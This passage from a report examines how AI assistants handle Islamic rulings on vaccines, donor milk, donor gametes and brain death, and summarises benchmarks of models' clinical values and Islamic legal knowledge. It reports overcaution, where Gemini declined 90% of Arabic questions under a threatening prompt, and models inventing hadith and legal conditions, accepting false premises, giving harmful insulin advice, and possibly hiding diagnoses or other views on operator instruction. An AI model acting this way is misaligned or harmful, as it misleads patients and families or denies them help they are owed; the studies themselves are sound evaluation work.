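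Asrori S. Karni, a deputy secretary-general of the national council, explains that the council and its East Java branch differ on whether transformation can purify material from a pig. Hanafi and Maliki jurists hold that a complete transformation purifies any impure thing, as when wine turns into vinegar. The East Java branch relied on them, although it usually follows the Shafi'i school. Karni writes that the national council accepts transformation for vinegar, tanned hides and fruit grown with impure fertiliser, but not for anything that comes from a pig. It follows the Shafi'i school here as a precaution, and because avoiding the material keeps Muslims out of the dispute. The council had applied the same standard in 2018 to a measles and rubella vaccine from the Serum Institute of India.

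AstraZeneca disputed the facts, saying on March 20 that its vaccine contained no animal products and did not come into contact with any during production, according to VOI's *Labeled Haram By MUI, AstraZeneca*. The council's halal auditors replied that published documents showed pig trypsin in an early stage of production, as VOI's *LPPOM MUI Proves The AstraZeneca Vaccines Containing Trypsin From Pigs* reports. If the company had proved that it used no pig trypsin at any stage, the national council would have lost its reason for forbidding the vaccine. A laboratory test that found no trypsin in the finished vial would not have been enough. Karni writes that using pig material is forbidden whether or not any remains at the end.

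The East Java branch's argument has its own weakness, because it isn't obvious that removing a substance transforms it. Wine itself becomes vinegar, but a manufacturer can just wash most of the trypsin out of a vaccine. *Religious position on COVID-19 vaccine*, from Singapore's religious council (Muis), applies the term "transformation" broadly, to processes such as filtration that leave a forbidden ingredient almost undetectable, and compares them to the processing of a rotavirus vaccine and of heparin. By this reasoning, the husband who asks whether his wife may have heparin might not need the rule of necessity.

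Both Indonesian rulings allow the AstraZeneca vaccine, but they differ for someone who could take a different one. MUI's *Hukum Penggunaan Vaksin Covid-19 Produk AstraZeneca* (2021) includes government figures showing that Indonesia wanted 426.8 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine but expected only 122.5 million by the end of 2021 from its deal with Sinovac, whose vaccine was already certified halal. The fatwa cites the medieval jurist al-Nawawi, who allowed impure medicine only if no pure substitute was available, and a maxim that a permission based on an excuse ends when the excuse does. The national permission would therefore lapse once there were enough halal doses for everyone. Even before then, a patient offered both vaccines should choose Sinovac's under the national ruling, whereas the East Java ruling gives no religious reason to prefer it.

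Where a patient lived also affected which ruling she was likely to hear. Syakriah (2021), in *Following MUI fatwa, AstraZeneca jabs sent to regions*, reports that the authorities sent most of Indonesia's AstraZeneca doses to East Java, where local religious leaders considered the vaccine halal. An assistant that gave only the national ruling could have contradicted those leaders by telling people in East Java that the vaccine was forbidden.

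### Donor milk

In Islamic law, a woman who breastfeeds someone else's baby boy becomes his milk mother, and he may not marry her or her daughters. Milk banks collect and often mix milk from many women, mainly for premature babies whose mothers can't produce enough. If nobody records whose milk a boy drank, he could unknowingly marry his milk sister.

In December 1985, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy prohibited milk banks in the Muslim world and forbade feeding babies from them. Al-Qaradawi had defended milk banks two years earlier at a meeting in Kuwait. He argued that the Qur'an refers to women who have suckled a child, and that a baby who drinks from a bottle or a tube has not suckled, so the milk does not create kinship. A few classical jurists, notably Ibn Hazm, had taken the same view of suckling. Most Sunni jurists hold that a woman's milk creates kinship however the baby swallows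 it, because it nourishes him. The two sides disagree about whether kinship depends on suckling or on nourishment, and therefore about whether the rule for breastfeeding extends to bottle-feeding.

The maxim on certainty doesn't settle the dispute over milk banks, just as it doesn't settle the one over brain death. Al-Qaradawi reasoned that if nobody knows who gave the milk or how much the baby drank, the kinship is doubtful and so has no legal effect. An opponent can reply that it is wrong to create such a doubt deliberately when a forbidden marriage could result. The schools also disagree about how many feeds create kinship. A single feed can be enough for Hanafis and Malikis, while Shafi'is generally require five. Ja'fari jurists require the baby to suckle at the breast, so milk banks cause them much less difficulty.

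Better records can remove much of the problem. A hospital could match each baby with one donor and tell both families, who would then know which marriages to avoid. The Sindh Institute of Child Health and Neonatology in Karachi planned Pakistan's first milk bank along similar lines, after the seminary Darul Uloom Karachi allowed it under certain conditions in a December 2023 fatwa. The seminary revised its fatwa on June 16, 2024. Within days, the institute stopped the bank and said it would seek further guidance from the seminary and from the Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises Pakistan's lawmakers. An assistant that relied on the 2023 fatwa would have been wrong about the seminary's position six months later.

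### Donor eggs and sperm

At the 1986 session in Amman where it accepted brain death, the academy also allowed married couples to use IVF or artificial insemination with their own egg and sperm, and prohibited donor eggs, donor sperm and surrogacy. Most Sunni jurists agree. They object that a donor brings a third person into the marriage, which many compare to adultery, and that donation confuses lineage, whose protection is one of the aims of the law.

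Ayatollah Khamenei's 1999 fatwa permits donation. He did not regard fertilising an egg in a laboratory as adultery, provided that nobody touched or looked at another person unlawfully. He dealt with lineage by treating the infertile parent much like an adoptive one, so the child inherits from the donor. Both sides want to protect lineage, but jurists who prohibit donation do so to keep lineage clear, while Khamenei permits it and tries to keep track of the child's lineage.

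Genetic testing can identify a donor, but it doesn't settle who the legal father is. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* describes a close precedent from 2002, when the Muslim World League's council accepted that DNA tests give certain or nearly certain results but held that they should support the established ways of proving paternity, not replace them. In classical law, those ways include the mother's marriage and a man's acknowledgement that the child is his.

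In practice, what a patient may do often depends on which religious authority they follow. A woman who follows Khamenei may use a donor egg if she meets his conditions, while a Sunni woman would normally be told it is forbidden. An assistant can't assume that every Shia patient may use donor sperm, because Sistani forbids it.

### Which disputes better facts could reduce

The table shows the main point at which the jurists part in each dispute, and what better facts could change.

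| Question | Opposing rulings | Where the jurists part | What better facts could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is brain death death? | Amman 1986: yes, if the brain is decomposing. Mecca 1987: no, but doctors may stop the ventilator | Analogy between soul and brain; maxim on certainty; authority of doctors | Whether a patient meets the 1986 definition, and how reliable the diagnosis is |
| Is a vaccine made with pig trypsin forbidden? | MUI 2021: yes, but usable from necessity. East Java 2021: no | Analogy: whether transformation can purify pig material | Whether the maker used pig trypsin, and whether a halal vaccine is available |
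| May babies use a milk bank? | International academy 1985: no. Al-Qaradawi 1983: yes | Analogy between breast and bottle; maxim on certainty | Whether families can identify the donor |
| May couples use donor eggs or sperm? | International academy 1986: no. Khamenei 1999: yes | Analogy with adultery; which authority the couple follows | Very little |

All four disputes involve analogy as well as medical facts, which limits what an assistant can achieve by explaining the science. But facts often decide whether a ruling's conditions apply, so the assistant can help by finding out which vaccines a clinic has in stock, or whether a milk bank records its donors. It shouldn't suggest that jurists who reject brain death would change their minds if they understood neurology, because many of them object to the analogy.

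Each stored ruling needs a date and, if possible, the circumstances it depended on. Kuwait's ministry changed its position after three years, and the Karachi seminary changed its position after six months. The Indonesian permission depended on a shortage, and a collection that held only the conclusion, "forbidden but permitted", would not show that the permission could end.

The patient's country is also a poor guide to which ruling she follows. Some Iranian ayatollahs disagree with Iranian law about brain death, and Indonesia's national council disagreed with its East Java branch about a vaccine. An assistant in Surabaya, the capital of East Java, would have needed both vaccine rulings and some idea of whose opinion the patient trusted.

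The assistant should also check whether the disagreement affects the family's decision. Opening with the fact that scholars disagree about whether the daughter's father is dead would be accurate, but she might think they disagree just as much about the ventilator. The assistant would help her more by saying that both international academies allow doctors to stop a ventilator after brain death, even though one of them doesn't yet regard the patient as dead, and that some scholars forbid it. It could then ask whether her father followed one of those scholars. If the hospital raised organ donation, the assistant would have to explain the dispute about death in full, because whether he may donate could depend on it.

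## What current models do with clinical values and Islamic rulings

To tell the daughter which scholars forbid stopping her father's ventilator, an assistant needs correct information about the scholars and their rulings. A model that keeps to the four principles must weigh them sensibly and respond to what patients want. One that reasons from Islamic law must get the rules exactly right, and one that refers questions to scholars must recognise which questions it can't answer reliably. Researchers tested all of these abilities in 2025 and 2026, but most tests of clinical values leave out Islam, and the tests of Islamic law don't cover medicine.

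### Weighing the four principles

In May 2026, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* introduced VALUEPRISM, a test that infers a model's values from the treatment it recommends. The test uses recommendations rather than asking models which principles they prefer because models, like doctors, often make choices that don't fit the values they state. VALUEPRISM has no right answers, unlike PrinciplismQA, whose marking schemes list the points a good answer should make.

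Each of the 50 cases describes a patient and two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different principles at the expense of others. In one case, keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will serves beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. A language model drafted the cases from published ones. Doctors reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited about half of the 50 they kept.

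Twenty-five doctors in the United States chose between two recommendations in every case. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, all from 2025, answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician. The doctors often disagreed. In 24 cases neither recommendation won more than 70% of their votes, and the median case split them roughly 18 to 7. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and its answers varied no more on cases that divided the doctors than on the rest.

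The models were consistent, but they still responded to the details of the cases. When the researchers reworded the cases without changing their meaning, three models changed fewer than 9% of their choices on average, compared with 3% when they saw the same wording twice. When the researchers reversed the values at stake, the models changed 23% of their choices.

To infer priorities from these choices, the researchers label each recommendation +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second recommendation's labels from the first's gives a difference d for each principle, between −2 and 2. The researchers then find the weights w that best fit the choices:

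log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A·d_A + w_B·d_B + w_N·d_N + w_J·d_J

Here p is the share of answers that favour the first recommendation, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Suppose the first recommendation promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while the second does the opposite, so d_A is 2 and d_B is −2. If a model's weight for autonomy is 0.5 higher than its weight for beneficence, the right-hand side equals 1, and the model should choose the first recommendation 73% of the time.

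Finally, the researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion magnifies differences, so a gap of 0.5 in weight gives autonomy almost seven times the share of beneficence. The doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7%. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave it 6.1% to 12.8%, and each was further from the doctors' combined profile than 95% of individual doctors were. The other eight models fell within the doctors' range.

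The profiles depend on how the cases are labelled, which is a matter of judgement. When eight doctors relabelled the cases, the models' ranking by distance from the doctors changed little, but the top principle changed for six of the twelve. A hospital could therefore use the test to spot a model with unusual priorities, but not to determine which principle ranks highest for a model.

For a hospital that buys a single model, the consistency of the model's answers probably matters more than which values it favors. According to *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the twelve models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did. But every family at that hospital would get the same model's answer, even on questions that split doctors 18 to 7. Families might not notice, because the models' explanations mentioned on average 86% of the principles on both sides before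 recommending one side.

VALUEPRISM can measure only the four principles. If a family wanted ventilation to continue because their marja' regards the father as alive, the labels could record this as autonomy or perhaps beneficence. A model that took the ruling into account would look the same as one that defers to any family that objects. The cases also make it hard to postpone a decision or consult anyone, so the test can't show whether a model would refer a religious question to a scholar.

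### Responding to stated preferences

An assistant that keeps the four principles has to change its advice when a patient states a preference, religious or not. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2025, do this. The models received two cases, one about a chemotherapy patient with no primary-care doctor and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case ended with either no stated preference or one of twelve statements, such as "quality of life matters more than length of life". The models made a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

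Every response from the four models acknowledged the patient's values. The average change in ratings ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. When a statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in that direction, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

A small change may be appropriate, since chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever the patient prefers. Claude and Gemini also started at 2 on average, so they had little room to become more conservative. The models produced the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked them. Still, the results suggest that an assistant's claim to have considered a patient's faith is poor evidence that its advice has changed.

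The models also differed when no preference was stated. GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, compared with 2.0 for Claude and Gemini. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect how a dying patient's options are presented before she states a preference.

Basu then tried six prompts meant to make GPT-5.2 more responsive to patients' preferences. The two best, one asking for a decision matrix and one asking the model to disclose its default values, each raised the number of changes in the right direction from four out of eight to five, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The preferences concerned matters such as risk, cost and natural treatments, and none was religious. A patient who says her marja' forbids a treatment is reporting an obligation, and models might respond to that quite differently.

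### Individualism and secular framing

Models may also favour the individual over the family without anyone asking them to. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Two of the dilemmas concern health. In one, the family of a person with severe anxiety opposes therapy as shameful. In the other, a patient doubts a prescribed treatment and relatives say nobody should question a doctor. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with answers to the World Values Survey from ten countries.

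On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, followed by India at 0.82. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan as group-minded.

The size of the gap is doubtful because the survey did not ask about these dilemmas. For example, Jeripity Venkata compares advice about an arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. The people in the dilemmas also show which choice they favor. The anxious one says "I genuinely need help", so advice to see a therapist may be a response to that request. The evidence that models respond to cultural cues is stronger. The English prompts scored 4.23 when the user named no country, but averaged 3.71 when the user claimed to come from one of nine countries outside the United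 States.

None of the ten countries is in the Middle East, and no user mentioned being Muslim. Even if one had, moving the advice towards local averages wouldn't necessarily make it more Islamic. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy leaves decisions about non-urgent treatment to the competent patient, so an "individualist" answer about therapy could fit Islamic law better than the family's opinion.

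This audit and VALUEPRISM also report different results for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 gave autonomy very little weight when it advised patients as a doctor, while GPT-5.4 pressed it strongly on people with personal dilemmas. The versions differ, but the role may also matter, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model treats autonomy the same way in every role.

Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, asked Arabic speakers from five countries to rate models' answers for cultural appropriateness. Their 1,623 prompts include 92 on health, the body and life. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 and explained why. Gemini 3.1 (2026) averaged 3.84 overall and 4.01 on the health prompts. Fanar 2.0 (2026), an Arabic-focused model from the researchers' own institute in Qatar, averaged 3.83 overall and 3.99 on health. GPT-5 (2025) averaged 3.55 and 3.76.

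Gemini and Fanar scored almost the same but lost marks for different reasons. Raters who gave Gemini a 1 or 2 cited secular or Western framing 28% of the time and scriptural or factual errors 6% of the time. For Fanar the figures were 6% and 29%, and its errors included misquoted verses and invented hadith.

Framing was easy to change. A single instruction to answer in line with Arab values raised Gemini's score from 3.92 to 4.57 and GPT-5's from 3.62 to 4.15, according to a scoring model that Altinisik and colleagues trained on the human ratings. The exception was prohibited conduct, where GPT-5's score fell from 3.60 to 3.31. Without the instruction, Gemini's score dropped to 3.26 when the researchers asked the same questions in English, so a bilingual family could get differently framed advice depending on which language they used.

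A hospital should be careful about training a model on such ratings. Raters also marked answers down for excessive neutrality, which accounted for 18% of Gemini's low scores. A "both sides" answer may well be misleading on a question that Islamic law settles, but it is accurate on brain death, where a model that had learned to please these raters might pick one side. The 50 answers that divided raters most each received both a 1 and a 5, usually with a coherent explanation for each score.

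### Keeping the schools apart

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give the ruling of a particular Sunni school. Its test, FiqhQA, has 120 questions, mostly about worship, with an answer for each of the four schools in Arabic and English. For example, Shafi'is and Hanbalis prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, while Hanafis and Malikis do not.

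GPT-4o, from 2024, did best of the six models, but only 46% of its English answers and 28% of its Arabic ones were fully correct. In English it got 56% of Hanafi rulings right and 37% of Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect that more Hanafi material is online, but any such advantage didn't carry over to Arabic, where GPT-4o's scores for the four schools ranged only from 26% to 30%. GPT-4o also drafted the questions and reference answers from an encyclopedia and marked the results, although people checked the drafts and a sample of the marks.

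*IslamicMMLU* tested 26 models in early 2026 and examines which school of Islamic law a model follows when the question doesn't name one. It has 800 multiple-choice questions on which the schools differ, and each of the four options is a different school's ruling. Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) chose each school about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic-focused models leaned slightly towards Hanafi rulings, choosing them 32% to 33% of the time.

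An even split, which the researchers treat as the unbiased result, is of little use to a patient. If a Maliki woman didn't mention her school, an evenly balanced model would give her the Maliki ruling about one time in four, and she wouldn't know when it had. The sensible response is to ask her which school she follows, but a model can't get credit for asking because the test accepts only a single letter as an answer.

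Another 3,200 questions in *IslamicMMLU* test knowledge of Islamic law. Scores ranged from 45.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, to 89.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Average scores across law, the Qur'an and hadith ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%. Some wrong answers gave the ruling of a different school from the one named in the question. That error would defeat the purpose of an assistant meant to follow the patient's own school.

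### Knowing the exact rule

Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) wrote the 718 items in *IslamicLegalBench* from 38 texts of seven legal schools, two of them Shia. The items cover subjects such as contracts, marriage and crime. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered in free text, without looking anything up. OpenAI's o3 marked the answers, and two specialists in Islamic law checked a sample of 140.

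GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct and a hallucination rate of 21.25%. The hallucination rate includes wrong answers and partly correct ones with invented details. Both figures are averages of 13 task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. Across all questions, GPT-5 got about 77% right, which is higher than the task average because it did very well on the largest and easiest task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on eight of the tasks, after the models had seen a few examples.

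| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named book covers a concept | 267 | 93.6 | 90.6 |
| Say whether a book cites another jurist, and who | 83 | 47.0 | 34.9 |
| List the conditions of a rule | 34 | 47.1 | 38.2 |
| Distinguish two similar rules | 21 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| Explain the reason behind a ruling | 63 | 77.8 | 74.6 |
| Apply a ruling to new facts by analogy | 12 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
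| Match a ruling to a legal maxim | 17 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
| Compare the positions of different schools or jurists | 5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

Both models were much better at explaining a ruling than at listing its conditions. Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that models can generalise about legal principles but invent plausible conditions when they haven't learned the text. This is a serious weakness in medicine, where the answer often depends on a condition. For example, a model that clearly explained the academy's 1986 ruling on brain death but left out the condition about decomposition of the brain would mislead the daughter about her father.

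The results on analogy matter for an assistant that derives its own rulings, but they come from only 12 questions. The comparison of schools has only five questions, and GPT-5's score on them rose from 20% to 60% after it saw examples. Those two extra correct answers account for the whole improvement in its overall score.

Elmahjub and colleagues also included 51 questions with a false premise, such as one that attributes a Hanafi book to the Malikis. After seeing examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 premises and GPT-5 accepted nine. Five of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the premises, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. Frightened relatives easily make this kind of mistake. The daughter's brother might ask how to report the hospital, "since every scholar forbids turning off a ventilator", and the assistant would have to correct him before it could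 help.

### Why the scores differ so much

The same model can look nearly expert on one test and unreliable on another. GPT-4o correctly answered 78.5% of the Islamic law questions in *IslamicMMLU*, but only 28% of its Arabic answers to FiqhQA were fully correct. GPT-5 scored 95.2% on IslamTrust, 83.5% on the law questions in *IslamicMMLU* and 67.65% on the 13 tasks of IslamicLegalBench.

One reason is that two of these tests are multiple choice, which makes them easier. With four options, a model that knows 71% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 78%.

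Marking explains more of the difference. In FiqhQA, another 53% of GPT-4o's Arabic answers were partly correct, and only 19% were entirely wrong. An answer could miss full marks for leaving something out or for adding relevant but unrequested information. IslamicLegalBench similarly gives full marks only to answers that contain every essential element of the reference answer. This strictness seems right for rulings with conditions, but it makes the scores hard to compare with multiple-choice scores.

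The tests also cover different subjects. IslamTrust covers only principles on which the Sunni schools agree, whereas Elmahjub and colleagues looked for legal texts that are less common online, so that models couldn't rely on memorisation. For a medical assistant, the open-ended tests are probably the better guide, because users won't give it a set of answers to choose from.

Those tests don't show how well an assistant would do if it could search for the rulings. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems under everyday conditions. These systems were also weaker on Islamic law and differences between schools than on the Qur'an and ethics, and they often gave incomplete references. People in Australia and the United Kingdom who asked the same questions generally got similar answers but different supporting sources. A hospital could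 avoid that variation by loading its own collection of rulings, though the model would still have to report each ruling's conditions accurately.

### Declining to answer

An assistant that refers hard questions to scholars must be able to identify which questions are hard for it. Elmahjub and colleagues found that models almost never declined to answer. When given examples, GPT-5 declined one of 718 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 27, and 22 of those were about which other jurists a book cites.

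Instructions can make a model more cautious, though not predictably. Atif and colleagues told three models they would go to jail unless they said "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, then asked them 48 questions in both Arabic and English. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025, declined 90% of the questions, got about 9% right and about 1% wrong. In English, it declined 20% and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o declined no questions in English and got about 45% wrong.

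Suppose again, as in the referral rule, that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −4 and a referral 0.2. With these illustrative values, Gemini averages about 0.23 per question in Arabic, where it is cautious, and about −1.1 in English. Its Arabic score is barely better than the 0.2 it would get by referring every question to a scholar, because it declines so many questions that it could have got right. If no scholar were available and a referral were worth −1, its Arabic score would fall to about −0.85.

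Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may judge their own knowledge much better. But accuracy and caution are separate abilities, so a hospital should test both in each language its patients use, since the same instruction had very different effects in Arabic and English.

### Diabetes medicines in Ramadan

Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, wrote 23 questions that a patient with diabetes or a relative might ask about adjusting medicines for the fast. Each question gave the patient's age, type of diabetes, medicines and doses. The researchers put every question to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), Gemini (Flash 3.1) and Microsoft Copilot, in English and Arabic, on March 1, 2026 and again two weeks later. They marked the 276 answers against the guideline of the International Diabetes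 Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan International Alliance.

The chatbots followed the guideline fully in 77% of the answers and partly in 12%. The other 11% (30 answers) contradicted it or gave harmful advice. The table shows how many of these 30 each chatbot gave, out of its 46 answers in each language.

| Chatbot | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 5 |
| Copilot | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini | 2 | 8 |

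Together the chatbots gave 11 such answers in English and 19 in Arabic. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the languages or between the chatbots, so this evidence gives a hospital no reason to choose Copilot over ChatGPT. The overall rate is still worrying, because if a patient gets an insulin dose wrong while fasting, her blood sugar can fall dangerously before sunset.

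The second round of answers often differed in quality from the first. The two answers to a question received the same mark for accuracy 67% of the time, compared with about 62% expected by chance. Some of the variation may come from the marking, since each answer got a single score from an evaluator who knew which chatbot had written it. Still, the results contrast with VALUEPRISM, because models that consistently choose the same side of an ethical dilemma may still give a patient good advice about insulin one day and bad advice two weeks later.

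Alomair and colleagues did not test chatbots on religious rulings. A chatbot could give a patient with type 1 diabetes a correct insulin schedule for Ramadan and get full marks for accuracy without mentioning that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy forbids her to fast.

### What the studies leave untested

None of these studies marks a model's answers against Islamic rulings on brain death, life support, organ donation or fertility treatment, and none includes the models released in autumn 2026. Newer models would probably answer questions about Islamic law more accurately, since scores on IslamTrust have risen quickly. It is less clear that they would behave differently on VALUEPRISM, because a more capable model can favour one side of a dilemma just as consistently.

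The studies also test abilities one at a time. A family needs an assistant that asks whom the patient follows, finds the right ruling, reports its conditions, and refers the question elsewhere when it finds none. Researchers could test these abilities together using rulings that are already public. They could describe the same father three times, once as a follower of Ayatollah Sistani, once as someone who accepts the academy's decisions, and once without saying which religious authority he follows. Muftis from the relevant schools could mark the religious content while neurologists checked the medicine. In the first case, a good answer would report that Sistani regards a patient with a beating heart as alive. In the second, it would mention decomposition of the brain. In the third, the assistant would have to ask the daughter whom her father followed.

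## Who may set the assistant's values, and what limits apply

Somebody has to decide that the assistant will ask the daughter whom her father followed and act on her answer. The company that trained the model could build this in, the health ministry could require it, the hospital could put it in the system prompt, the doctor on duty could insist on it, or the daughter could volunteer the information. These parties may want different things, so the assistant needs an order of authority among them, and perhaps some protections that none of them can remove.

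### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the new headings: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values is religious, and they overlap considerably with the four principles. Minimising harm resembles non-maleficence, human agency resembles autonomy, and care resembles beneficence. Justice has no obvious counterpart, although the October 2025 version had a separate fairness rule that no customer could switch off.

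Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean the businesses that build on its models, so a hospital with its own assistant counts as one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

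OpenAI (2025) gave detailed instructions on contested values. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. It should still say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should present less mainstream religious traditions with respect and in context. In an example about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan, a good answer explains why people value it and mentions the criticism, while a bad one says that modern courts should replace it. A model that treated fatwas in the same way would explain what a ruling means to a family and wouldn't suggest asking a bioethicist instead.

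A hospital can override this neutrality. In OpenAI's example, a business tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same rule, a hospital could tell its assistant to answer every question according to one council's position, and the daughter might never learn that other scholars disagree. The ban on lying was also a default that a business could override with an explicit instruction, although misleading people might still break OpenAI's usage policies. A hospital that told its assistant to hide a cancer diagnosis at the family's request would therefore not have broken a fixed rule on honesty.

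OpenAI promises that when it adapts its own products, such as ChatGPT, to a region, it will override only the weakest level of its rules, except to comply with the law. It also promises to be open about when local laws significantly change the model's behaviour. A government can therefore change ChatGPT's answers by passing a law, but not just by declaring that its people hold different values. OpenAI encourages businesses that build their own assistants to keep these promises too, but doesn't require it.

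Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets businesses restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against its users. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk.

A company's published rules for its models describe what it is aiming for. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, so a hospital can't treat a published rule as a guarantee of how a model will behave.

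### The case for each party, and the abuse it invites

Only the developer can train the model, so a protection it builds in reaches every hospital that uses it, including one where nobody has thought about the system prompt. If the developer publishes its rules, outsiders can also criticise them. But control over training also lets one company set religious defaults for millions of patients who never chose it. Mohammed Ghaly, the scholar who studied how the fiqh academies work with physicians, warns in The Peninsula's *AI-enabled healthcare ethics* (2024) that the priorities of profit-driven technology companies often conflict with the moral principles of healthcare.

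A developer's influence can also be hard to notice. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated medical index and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Whoever chooses the sources in that index decides which evidence the hospital's assistant is likely to find.

A health ministry has a public mandate and can bring jurists and doctors together before it makes a rule. The Saudi resuscitation policy, which rests on a fatwa, shows that health authorities already turn religious rulings into clinical procedure. Ghaly argues that if an AI tool injures a patient after a recognised licensing body has approved it, responsibility could shift to that body, which gives it good reason to set conditions. But a ministry could make the state's preferred school of law the only one available in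 every hospital. Officials who can judge whether a model reads scans accurately are not specially qualified to choose between Hanafi and Ja'fari jurists.

The hospital knows its own patients, can test a prompt on the model it uses, and can change the prompt the day a council revises a fatwa. Ghaly would let physicians, possibly with advice from an ethics committee, decide case by case how much accuracy to give up for a tool whose reasoning they can follow. If two tools are equally accurate, effective and safe, he prefers the more transparent one. This preference would favour an assistant that shows where each ruling comes from. But a hospital also needs to free beds and collect payment, and could have its assistant bring up withdrawal of treatment early. A hospital run by a religious body might have its assistant leave out a lawful treatment that the body disapproves of.

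Clinicians see the patient and are responsible for the treatment, so there is good reason to let them correct the assistant's medical statements. This does little to justify letting them set its religious statements, which could then change depending on who is on duty. Some Muslim clinicians in Britain found do-not-resuscitate orders distressing, although most published fatwas would allow them for a dying patient. An assistant that followed such a clinician might give a patient the clinician's moral objections instead of the ruling of the patient's own scholar.

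The patient has the strongest claim to decide the religious question, because nobody else can say with authority which religious authority she follows. Abuse of that claim comes mostly from other people. OpenAI's order of authority gives weight to the "user", which in practice means whoever is typing. If a husband types his wife's questions or sets up her account, the assistant will follow his instructions and the school he names. A hospital that wants the assistant to follow the patient's values has to establish who the patient is and hear from her directly.

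No single party should set all of the assistant's values and limits. The developer is best placed to build in protections that nobody can remove, and the law determines what the hospital may do. The hospital can choose and test the sources, the clinician can check the medical facts, and the patient can say whose rulings she wants. This still leaves the hospital with some power it shouldn't have, because a patient can't follow a scholar through the assistant if the hospital has left his rulings out. She should at least be able to see which authorities the hospital's sources cover.

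### Islamic accounts of who is responsible

In November 2024, the World Innovation Summit for Health, a Qatar Foundation initiative, published *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues, 2024). The report builds its account on God, the patient and the physician. God owns the human body, and the patient is its trustee, with authority to make medical decisions. The physician must obtain consent except in cases such as emergencies or risks to public health. Physicians may also have to tell patients that they are using AI, because it is an emerging technology. It seems reasonable to extend that duty to telling patients whose ethics the AI follows.

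*Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that only human beings can be religiously accountable. An AI system may influence a decision but can't bear moral responsibility for it. The paper reduces the framework to three conditions for a treatment that uses AI: God permits it, the patient consents to it, and a competent physician performs it.

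Each condition limits what the other parties can do. A patient can't make a forbidden treatment lawful by choosing it, and a ministry's approval of a treatment doesn't count as the patient's consent. Someone still has to say what God permits, so applying the first condition requires choosing a scholar. Ghaly and colleagues note a debate over whether physicians are liable for procedures that a patient has agreed to but God has not permitted. A Muslim doctor might therefore object to an assistant that helps a patient arrange such a procedure with him.

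The chapter proposes spreading liability beyond the treating physician to the medical team, the licensing institution and the AI's developers. Ghaly connects companies' liability to a position the International Islamic Fiqh Academy took in 2004. These proposals concern injuries and don't by themselves show who should choose an assistant's values. For example, a company can owe damages for a wrong insulin dose without having any say in whether the patient fasts.

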